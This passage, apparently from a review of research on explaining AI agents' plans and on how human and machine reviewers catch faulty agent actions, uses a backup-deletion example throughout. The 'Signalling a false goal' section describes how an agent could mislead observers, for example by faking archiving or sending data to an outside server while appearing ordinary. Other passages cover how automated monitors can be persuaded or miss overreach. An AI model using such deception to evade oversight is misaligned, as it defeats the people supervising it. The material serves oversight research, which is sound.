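Both groups could ask for alternative plans, so the comparison between them shows the benefit of highlighting, not of contrastive explanation itself. The researchers measured people's satisfaction but didn't test whether they understood the plan or could spot a bad one. Several participants wanted more than a comparison of plans, and one asked for "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided".

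### Guessing what the reviewer believes

The 2017 method assumes that the agent has the reviewer's beliefs in a PDDL file, though its developers acknowledge that in practice the agent would have to learn them. Suppose the agent wrongly assumes the reviewer knows that the ledger has no copy. The plan then looks optimal in the agent's estimate of the reviewer's model, so the agent explains nothing. The reviewer, who thinks there is a copy, strikes out the copying step as a waste of time. Unless something else enforces the rule about copies, the ledger is lost.

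Sreedharan and colleagues handle some of this uncertainty by choosing facts that settle the question for every set of beliefs the person might hold, as in the Mars rover example. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) instead uses a language model to predict, from the person's questions, how their beliefs differ from the robot's. The person doesn't have to describe everything they believe, but the prediction can be wrong.

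*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) rejects the whole approach for people taking over a task from someone else. It argues that nobody can verify an estimate of the recipient's beliefs, so nobody could judge the resulting explanations without further assumptions. Its system reconciles information about the state of the task and records where each item came from. For the backups, that could mean attaching "No other copy of ledger-2019, according to today's comparison of folders" to every request, whatever the reviewer is likely to know. This seems better when the fact is short and the loss is permanent, since a reviewer who already knew it wastes only a few seconds.

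Contrastive explanation avoids the guess, but the reviewer has to think of an alternative and express it using the actions and objects in the planning files. A reviewer who sees nothing odd in the plan won't ask about it.

### Good enough plans

Model reconciliation explains a plan by showing that no better one exists. Few everyday plans meet that standard, and Krarup and colleagues note that for problems with numbers and durations, finding the best plan is undecidable in general. The reviewer and the agent may also disagree about what makes one plan better than another.

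Careful plans are especially hard to explain this way. Suppose the agent copies all thirty folders before deleting them, in case some of the existing copies are damaged. This plan takes 60 steps. If the agent's model doesn't include the possibility that a copy is damaged, the plan isn't optimal even for the agent, and no set of true corrections will make 29 of those copies look worthwhile. If the model lacks the rule about copies, it is easy to justify deleting all thirty folders without copying them, because that plan reaches the goal in the fewest steps.

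One reply is to lower the standard. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a version in which the plan only has to be at least as good as the particular alternatives the reviewer has in mind. This usually needs fewer corrections and is closer to what people ask. The 2017 paper also suggests accepting plans that are nearly optimal.

Comparing the agent's plan with a single alternative doesn't show that every alternative of that kind is worse. When Krarup's planner returns a 23.5-minute plan in which Tom loads the pallet, the user learns only that this particular plan is slower. Sreedharan and colleagues also make this point, but they think an example can still help someone understand. If the planner is good, one example is enough for a reviewer who only wants to know whether an obvious improvement exists.

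### Agreement without truth

Whether an explanation is complete depends on what the reviewer believes after hearing it, not on what is on the drive. Suppose the agent relies on last Tuesday's list, which shows a copy of the ledger in an archive that somebody has since cleared. It plans thirty deletions and no copying. The reviewer has heard that the archive was cleared and objects. The shortest explanation, that ledger-2019 has another copy, is complete, one fact long and monotonic, but false.

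Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the robot's model, which rules out deliberate lies but not honest mistakes. They point out that without this requirement, the same search could produce explanations the robot knows to be untrue. They also mention that the person could argue back and get the robot's model changed, but their method only moves the person's beliefs towards the robot's.

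True corrections can also leave a reviewer misinformed. Suppose the agent knows that the archive deletes everything after a year, while the reviewer thinks it keeps files for ever. Telling the reviewer "The ledger has no other copy" is enough to get the copying step approved, so the search for a minimal explanation stops there. Asking for a monotonic explanation wouldn't help, because the plan still achieves its stated goal after the reviewer learns about the archive. Only the full list of differences would include the deletion rule, which matters to someone who has to keep the accounts. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that one could call minimal explanations "lies by omission", since they may depend on the person's false beliefs.

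If the agent and the reviewer share a mistake, the method produces no explanation. For example, if both wrongly believe that every old folder has a copy, thirty deletions look optimal to both.

Even so, a short explanation gives the reviewer something to check. The single correction in it is where the agent and the reviewer disagree, so the reviewer should treat it as a claim and ask for evidence. If the agent replies "ledger-2019 has another copy", a program can look for that copy before the agent acts.

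### Reasons written by a language model

Most agents explain themselves in prose that isn't derived from a planning model. Asked why it plans to copy the ledger, a language model might write "to follow best practice for data safety". That may be true, but the way the model produced the sentence doesn't ensure that it is complete, or that it gives the reason the step is in the plan. Anthropic's experiment with hints showed that models often don't mention hints that influenced their answers. The assistive robotics system, which uses a language model to predict what a person has misunderstood, has the same limitation, because it doesn't prove that correcting the misunderstanding would justify the plan.

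If the agent has to state its reason as a fact about the drive, such as "ledger-2019 has no other copy", a program can check that fact. If a domain file exists, a planner can also test whether the fact justifies the extra step.

Without a domain file, the reviewer can still ask for a second plan instead of a reason. If the reviewer asks "Why not keep the ledger?", the agent could respond with a plan that keeps it, and software could preview both plans. The reviewer would then see that the original plan deletes 30 folders and frees 600 GB, while the alternative deletes 29 and frees 580 GB. An agent could still write a weak alternative, on purpose or not, so the comparison is more useful when the reviewer chooses the constraint and a separate program produces the previews.

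## Legible, predictable and explicable behaviour

A person can also work out what an agent intends by watching it. Robotics researchers have studied this most, because someone clearing a table beside a robot arm has no time to review its plans. In their work, "legible" describes movement whose goal an observer can quickly infer, rather than text that a reviewer can read.

### Three definitions

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference to handwriting. Friends who opened your diary would expect your usual scrawl, but you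 would have to make an effort to write legibly for them.

A third term comes from automated planning. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, call a plan explicable if it is close to what the observer expects, given a known goal. Unlike predictability, this allows for an observer who is wrong about the agent. In their example, a robot avoids the direct route because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm finds the detour inexplicable. They also use "predictable" in their own sense, for behaviour that leaves few ways to finish. If an agent deletes the old backups in alphabetical order, for example, an observer can soon guess which folder is next.

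Explicable behaviour isn't always good behaviour. If the observer wrongly believes that ledger-2019 has another copy and no rule requires the agent to make one, the most explicable behaviour is to skip the copying rather than explain it, and the company loses its accounts.

### Inferring the goal from part of a path

Dragan and colleagues assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, so a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. With an approximation, this gives the probability that the robot is heading for goal G after it has moved from its start S to a point Q:

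```
P(G | path so far)  ∝  P(G) × exp(−C − V(Q,G)) / exp(−V(S,G))
```

Here P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved, C is the cost of the path so far, and V(Q,G) is the cost of the lowest-cost path from Q to G. In effect, the formula compares the cost of reaching each goal by way of Q with the cost of going there directly.

Suppose the robot starts at (0,0), the possible goals are (1,10) and (−1,10), both are equally likely at first, and cost is distance. The goals are equally far from the start, and the path so far is the same length whichever goal the robot has, so only the remaining distances matter. Halfway along the straight path to the first goal, at (0.5,5), the robot is 5.02 from the first goal and 5.22 from the second. The probability of the first goal is e^−5.02 / (e^−5.02 + e^−5.22), or only about 0.55. If the robot goes through (2,5) instead, the distances are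 5.10 and 5.83, and the probability is about 0.68.

The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the movement, giving early moments more weight. If the movement lasts T, a typical weight at time t is T − t. The predictability score is exp(−cost), so it falls quickly as the path gets longer. The table assumes the robot moves at a constant speed.

| Path to the first goal | Extra length | Probability of that goal at the midpoint or bend | Legibility score | Predictability, relative to the straight path |
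|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Through (2,5) | 4% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Through (5,5) | 34% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

The two scores move in opposite directions. The exact probabilities depend on the units of cost, which represent how strictly the observer expects the robot to be efficient. If every distance counted ten times as much, the observer would be 88% sure of the robot's goal halfway along the straight path, and the robot would have little reason to bend its path.

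The model is flawed because it scores wider bends as more legible without limit. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that maximising legibility can make a robot's path arbitrarily unpredictable. They suspected that real observers would stop comparing the two goals and decide that the robot was broken or doing something else. Their remedy is to limit the robot's exaggeration by capping how inefficient its path can be.

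### The original experiments

To test the two definitions, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos in which a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reached towards one of two objects that stood close together. The reach was either direct or exaggerated to one side.

Some viewers didn't know the target and stopped the video when they thought they knew it. On a scale that gives early correct guesses higher scores, exaggerated reaches averaged 6.75 and direct ones 5.73, while random guessing would average 2.5. Other viewers knew the target, drew the path they expected, and rated how well the video matched it. Direct reaches scored 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant but small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation.

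The results on predictability also varied by character, and were clear for the dot. For the person, the paper reports the result as support but prints a p-value of 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a misprint. For HERB, viewers found the direct reach no more expected than the exaggerated one. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach, they got five different answers. One thought its hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time.

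A second experiment used the dot to test the cap and collected 297 usable responses. Legibility rose as the researchers allowed more exaggeration, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. They were more confident and more often right with moderate exaggeration than with none or the maximum. With the maximum, they were also more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

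### An observer who stops understanding

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, extend the model so that the observer considers, besides the goals they have thought of, the hypothesis that they don't understand the agent at all. The model represents this hypothesis as an agent that acts at random. Explicability is then the total probability that the observer gives to all the other hypotheses.

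Their example is an office robot that can't move upwards on its grid. If it goes past the mail, an observer who thinks it must be fetching either mail or coffee will conclude that it is fetching coffee. An observer who knows that it might also be emptying the bins, or doing something they haven't thought of, can't conclude this.

Some invented figures show how the model applies to the backups. Suppose a colleague watching the drive is 95% sure that the agent is clearing old backups, and thinks there is a 5% chance that they don't understand what it is doing. An agent clearing old backups has a 1 in 30 chance of picking any particular old folder first, and perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking any particular newer one first by mistake. A random agent has a 1 in 40 chance of picking any particular folder first.

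If the agent first deletes a folder from last week, its explicability drops from 95% to 7%, and the colleague should intervene. If it first deletes ledger-2019, its explicability rises to 96%, even though this is the worst deletion on the drive.

### Recent experiments

In the original experiments, people watched videos and had nothing else to do. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk up and down a two-metre-wide hallway while a robot came the other way. Of the robot's five steering methods, one made its destination clear, three signalled which side it would pass on, and one signalled nothing.

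Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing. People could already see that the robot was going to the other end of the hallway, but they needed to know which side to take. The researchers measured how long before their closest point the robot and the person were on course to pass comfortably. This was 1.63 seconds with the best method of signalling a side, 0.28 with no signal and 0.08 when the robot signalled its destination. People also rated the robot as more competent when it chose its side in response to their movements than when it kept to a fixed side.

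Another 45 people did the same task while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. The early signal still helped: 2.35 seconds with the best method and 0.81 with none. People walked more smoothly beside the robot that used the best method, but they didn't rate it any higher. The researchers had expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence of this.

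In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared movement with other signals. They showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked them to choose what it would do next from six possible answers.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movements, such as leaning or crouching | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken phrase | 82% |
| Written phrase | 88% |

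Body movements made people more accurate but slightly less confident than no signal. Adding a second signal to a spoken or written phrase didn't improve accuracy. The researchers hadn't optimised the movements for legibility, and they point out that online videos may overstate how well text and speech work, since a real street is noisy and people may be standing in the wrong place to read a sign. Even so, the gap between words and movement is large. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, argue that movement should be the main way a robot makes itself understandable, with other cues as a supplement. That is hard to reconcile with these figures when the robot can use a few words.

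Knowing where a robot is going may also do little to help people catch its mistakes. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and to push it back on course when necessary. The arm was set to succeed in 75% of its 64 attempts for some participants and in 25% for others. Its movements were direct, legible, or misleading (heading first towards the wrong holes).

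The robot's style of movement made no significant difference to how accurately people judged when to step in. Its competence did make a difference, but not in the way the researchers expected. People failed to correct 11.3% of the bad robot's mistakes and 2.8% of the good robot's. They also made needless corrections to 9.8% of the good robot's successes and 2.0% of the bad robot's. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

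With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from legible movement. Also, in half of the planned failures, the arm aimed close to the right hole and missed, so knowing its target early wouldn't have helped much. In the ledger case, too, a reviewer can know exactly what the agent is trying to do and still not see the mistake.

### Software agents

None of these experiments involved software agents, so applying their results to agents takes some guesswork. One problem is the assumption that people expect the shortest path, which Chakraborti and colleagues think is reasonable for movement but not for tasks, where people's expectations differ widely. If five people can't agree on how a robot will reach for a bottle, they are unlikely to agree on which commands an agent will use to clear a drive. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest learning expectations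 from what people demonstrate and from when they intervene. But people left more than a tenth of the bad robot's mistakes uncorrected, so a failure to intervene is doubtful evidence that they expected what they saw.

Speed is another problem, because an agent can delete thirty folders before anyone has read the first folder's name. "Early" therefore has to mean before the first irreversible action. The legibility score could reflect this by giving no weight to anything after that point.

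A software agent can still do something like bending its path. Listing the folders by date is consistent with deleting them, archiving them or writing a report on them, much as the straight path is consistent with both goals. If the agent first moves the thirty folders into one called "deleting on Friday", its purpose is obvious before anything is deleted. This takes a few extra steps and frees no space until Friday, but a colleague who never saw the plan might notice ledger-2019 there and take it out.

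The hallway results suggest that an agent should signal whatever will affect the observer soonest. Colleagues need to know which folder the agent will touch next, and whether they can stop it, more than they need to know that its goal is to free 500 GB. A software agent can easily write this in a line of text, so it has less need of legible actions than a robot does.

But people rarely watch software agents work. Someone who reads the log a week later doesn't need legible actions, because the result already shows what the agent was doing. A monitoring program could apply the same formulas to each command as the agent issues it. With the invented figures above, it would raise an alarm over the newer folder but not the ledger.

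Legibility also depends on what the observer can see. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, found that the angle from which people watch a robot arm affects how legible its movement is. For a software agent, the equivalent of the viewing angle is which records the observer has. Someone who sees only a drive's free space can't tell whether the agent deleted a folder or moved it to another disk.

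### Signalling a false goal

An agent that can work out how to reveal its goal can use the same calculation to hide it. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the method to deception. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) presents a trained system with a single setting that adjusts motion from highly legible to deliberately ambiguous, and suggests that ambiguity may be useful against adversaries. The system was tested only in simulation, without human observers.

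Suppose the robot's goal in the worked example is the second one, at (−1,10), but it goes through (2,5) first. At the bend, the observer gives the wrong goal a probability of 0.68, and keeps favouring it until the robot has covered 83% of its path. The false signal makes the path about 12% longer than going straight, because the robot has to come back, whereas the honest signal added 4%.

A robot has to travel extra distance to mislead an observer, which gives the observer some protection. A software agent can mislead with much less effort. It can create a folder called "archive", copy one file into it and start deleting, and anyone watching the first few commands would think it was archiving.

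An agent can also do everything the observer expects and something else. Chakraborti and colleagues note that behaviour can be explicable or predictable even when the observer is wrong about the goal, as long as the agent achieves the expected goal along the way. An agent that cleared the old backups and also sent the accounts to an outside server would look ordinary to an observer who watched the drive but not the network.

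An observer misled by a robot often has time to recover, because the arm has to turn towards its real target before reaching it. But the agent's first command that doesn't fit the false goal may be the deletion itself.

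## How the form of a plan affects the errors reviewers find

A preview that lists ledger-2019 on its nineteenth line protects the accounts only if the reviewer notices that line. Researchers have tested how often people notice such errors in formal specifications, step-by-step plans, records of finished work and permission prompts.

A reviewer can err by approving a faulty plan or by rejecting a sound one. Counting only the faults caught would give a perfect score to someone who rejects everything. The reviewer's confidence also matters, because someone who approves a faulty plan with misgivings is probably more likely to keep a backup than someone who feels sure.

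Suppose an agent writes 100 plans, ten of them faulty, and reviewers approve 90% of the sound plans and 70% of the faulty ones. They approve 81 sound plans and 7 faulty ones, so about 8% of the approved plans are faulty, compared with 10% without review. The reviewers rejected three faulty plans and nine sound ones. If they had approved 90% of both kinds, the faulty share would have stayed at 10% however long they spent reading.

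### Formal specifications

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check rules that limited one team's plans in a simulated game of capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time. Each person saw 30 sets of rules and chose one of three answers for each set. They could answer that the rules were valid, meaning every plan that obeyed them would win, that no plan could obey them, or that some plan could obey them and still lose.

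People were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the sets of rules were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. People usually recognised valid rules but were usually wrong about rules that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped there. A reviewer makes the same mistake with "free 500 GB from the old backups" if they picture one harmless selection of folders and don't consider the other 174,436 selections.

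Some sets of rules appeared as a formula, others as indented English text or a decision tree. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although people preferred the text. Familiarity with formal methods went with somewhat higher scores, but the 13 participants who knew those methods well were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. All the participants were new to the task and the rules were short, so accuracy might improve with practice and fall with longer rules.

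These results count against relying on a person to read a domain file and notice that `remove` lacks a precondition, but not against automatic validators, which aren't subject to fatigue. Siu and colleagues also collected 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable, and found that none had tested this claim on anyone except the paper's authors.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, a related language, after two of them heard a speaker explain it wrongly to an audience that didn't notice. Over two years they ran four rounds of questions with 11 to 90 people each. The participants were students on a logic course in three rounds and researchers who already knew the language in the other. They translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and in the last three rounds they also judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula.

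The researchers made errors similar to the students'. Writing formulas from English produced the most errors, and a mistake in a rule affects every plan that a program checks against it. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the judgements about sequences and found that people had the most trouble with sequences that broke the formula, so people leaned towards approval here too.

Siu and colleagues also describe experiments on Z, another specification language, in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when the symbols referred to real things. Reviewers would be prone to the same mistake with a predicate called `safe-to-delete`.

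### Step-by-step plans

People find numbered steps in English much easier to read, but they don't necessarily find the faults in them. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. GPT-3.5 wrote the plans, and an agent carried them out in a simulation. Three plans were sound and three had faults. Some participants could edit the plans and others could only read them, but all said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

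About 87% of those who could only read the plans trusted them, whether the plans were sound or faulty, so their answers did not help identify the faulty ones.

The clearest case was a request for two currency exchanges. The plan put both into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, so it always missed an exchange. Between 80% and 89% of participants trusted this plan. The other faulty plans are weaker evidence, because participants were judging the outcome. The agent often completed the credit card task despite the flaw in its plan, and it usually failed the travel task despite a sound plan, because it chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The three faulty plans were also for the three tasks that people had rated riskiest, so He and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of fault and risk.

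Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. Editing raised success on the currency task from zero to 10–13%, but lowered it from 89–95% to 75–82% on an alarm-setting task where the original plan was sound. It also lowered people's confidence in the plans without making their trust any more accurate.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, compared plans from two sources. The plans told a robot how to move balls between rooms. A formal solver always produced correct ones, while GPT-4o's were correct half the time. Thirty people judged two plans under each of four conditions:

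| Source of the plan | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Formal solver | 88% |
| Language model | 76% |
| Language model, with an explanation | 88% |
| Language model, after the person asked for a rewrite | 69% |

The difference between the solver and the plain language model wasn't statistically significant. It may also be a poor measure of how easy the plans were to judge, because someone who accepted every plan would score 100% on the solver's plans and 50% on the model's.

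The explanations helped significantly, but the researchers wrote them by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was correct. People still gave the wrong verdict about one time in eight. An agent that hasn't detected that its plan is faulty couldn't supply an explanation like that.

Before learning whether the plan was right, people rated their trust in the solver at 5.7 on a seven-point scale and their trust in the language model at 4.0. They trusted the language model slightly more when they could ask it to rewrite part of a plan, but their judgements got no better. Neither change was statistically significant, but Chen and colleagues suspect that being able to revise a plan makes people less critical of the result.

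### Displays of an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) next tested how much detail to show and how to arrange it, in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent answered questions by browsing the web, and participants mostly checked its finished work rather than a plan. Checking finished work should be easier, because the evidence already exists.

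In the first study, the display listed every step, with summaries in between. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it. Only three of those six users noticed the guess, and none of the three reached the correct answer.

The second study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the sequence of actions, a text summary that linked each claim to a screenshot, and a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

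| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 100% |

Each display came with different tasks, so some of this difference may be due to the tasks. But people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart displayed the process most prominently and left out most of how the agent had carried it out. The three-line backup plan also makes the process easy to see and leaves out most of how the agent will carry it out.

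In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full list of steps. Each requirement had a tick, question mark or cross, and a link to the evidence. Twelve new people judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one, and half of the answers were wrong.

Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but when they missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. With so few people, the true effect on confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

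The ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers had based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met still got a green tick. For the backups, a tick beside "Every deleted folder has another copy" would be strong evidence if a program had compared the folders, but if the tick came from the agent, it would only make the reviewer more confident in the agent's mistake.

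### Permission prompts

Many reviewers never see a whole plan, only a series of requests, each to run one command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

These figures show that prompts seldom change what the agent does, but not how many harmful requests people approve. If 3% of the requests were harmful, an attentive reviewer would approve 97%, and so might someone who clicked "yes" almost every time without reading. To tell the two reviewers apart, we need to know which requests should have been refused.

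Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, a far higher rate than for single commands. A rejected plan may have had a fault, or the user may have wanted something else. The figure also doesn't show how many of the approved plans were faulty.

Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure how often people refuse dangerous commands, which approval rates can't show. It hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and, at some point in each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate was about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

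Auto mode, in which a language model screens each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and it didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Even so, catching 13.6% of dangerous commands is far below the 50% chance of catching a fault used in the earlier calculation about reading the folder names. At the lower rate, reading the thirty names would be worth $136 instead of $500. That still easily justifies $5 of the reviewer's time, but the company would lose the accounts in most cases where the plan threatened them.

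Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle these prompts, first in 18 interviews and then in a survey. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions:

- 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default.
- 34% said they had become less careful over time.
- 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

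One interviewee who reads each request called it "really exhausting". These accounts are self-reported, and the testers' results suggest that careful reading is less common, or less effective, than people believe. The extra attention to deletions is a good sign for the ledger, but it would soon fade over thirty deletions in a row.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether writing rules in advance solves fatigue, using 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to allow or deny every action. A second group decided only the actions that an automatic reviewer passed on to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never"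 for four kinds of action, including deletion.

| | Decide on each action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group with rules did worst, though after correction for multiple comparisons, only its difference from the first group was statistically reliable. Rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until the assistant was about to act, and then they usually said yes. In the second group, the automatic reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who approved almost half of them.

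Yan couldn't establish why the rule-writers approved more. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person might be glad for the assistant to call the airport without being asked. But the assistant asked rule-writers 56 times about an unrequested action that the same person had earlier said it should never take, and they approved 24. People in all three groups felt equally in control.

A rule such as "never delete a folder without a verified copy" would have settled the question about the backups in advance, but the experiment's interface didn't allow rules that specific.

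### Machine reviewers

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can still be persuaded. Auto mode's reviewer therefore sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a dangerous command, and removes tool output because an attacker might hide instructions there. Leaving these in made the reviewer worse at catching overreach.

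An early version of this reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. That is a bad sign for the ledger, because a reviewer could easily take the instruction "delete the old backups" as consent to delete all thirty.

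Removing tool output also hides facts. If the agent had run a comparison showing that ledger-2019 has no copy, this reviewer wouldn't see the result. Anthropic later gave the reviewer selected facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. In tests with attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the reviewer then missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. A count of each folder's copies could be added in a similar way.

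A machine can also criticise a whole plan before the agent starts. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent that reviews and improves plans in Jules, the company's coding agent, when no person will read them. Google reports that task failures fell by 9.5%. If that is a relative reduction, an agent that failed 20 of every 100 tasks before would now fail about 18.

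Google gives no sample size or method for its figure. The critic rewrites plans as well as judging them, so the figure doesn't show how many faults the critic finds or how many sound plans it makes worse. The judge that Oota and colleagues tested read only a plan's text and could hardly predict whether the plan would succeed. A critic for Jules may do better if it can look at the code the plan is about.

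### Where the results agree

Some of the experiments provide enough data to repeat the calculation from the start of the section. The last column uses that example's assumption that 10% of the items are faulty.

| Who judged what | Faulty items accepted | Sound items accepted | Faulty share of what they accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: people who could only read the plan | 87% | 87% | 10% |
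| Anthropic: testers approving commands | 86% | Not reported | At least 9% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: standard display | 46% | 92% | 5% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: new display | 46% | 100% | 5% |
| Yan: people deciding on each action | 40% | 94% | 5% |

People accepted most of the sound items in every experiment that reported it, but the number of faulty ones they let through varied widely. The people in the last three rows had some advantages. In the web-browsing experiment, they knew their job was to find errors, and they could look up the answer. Yan's participants read a plain description of what each action would do, such as "permanently delete an old work timesheet", whereas Anthropic's testers saw a command in the middle of other work. This suggests stating an action's consequence helps, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

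The most consistent result is that reviewers lean towards approval. This happens with formal rules, numbered plans, finished work and single commands, among students, engineers and the general public. Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right. Siu's experts were as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, the redesigned display made people more confident when they missed errors, and Yan's rule-writers felt in control while they blocked the least. Nobody has shown that a change of layout alone makes people catch more faults. The best evidence for such an effect is the specification display in the second web-browsing study, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers balanced the tasks.

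Three of the studies had 12 people each, too few to detect a modest improvement. Participants risked at most a small bonus, and none stood to lose their own files. They might be more careful if their company's accounts were at stake, or less careful because faults are rarer at work than in an experiment that makes half the answers wrong. The two 2025 experiments used plans from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to spot, so researchers need to repeat those experiments with newer models.

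Newer designs address some of these problems. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) plants plausible errors, including missing steps, in some plans and leaves others without errors. But each task has a different kind of error, so the design can't show which kind people miss most often. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Two of the screens contain the same facts, but one arranges them by time and the other by their combined consequences, which separates the effect of arrangement from that of content.

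The ledger is a harder problem than any of the faults in the table, which people could find by reading the screen or looking something up. To save the accounts, a reviewer has to combine a fact about the drive with a legal duty that the plan doesn't mention. Researchers could test this by giving some reviewers the thirty folder names and others the same names with the number of copies beside each, then counting how many in each group stop the deletion.
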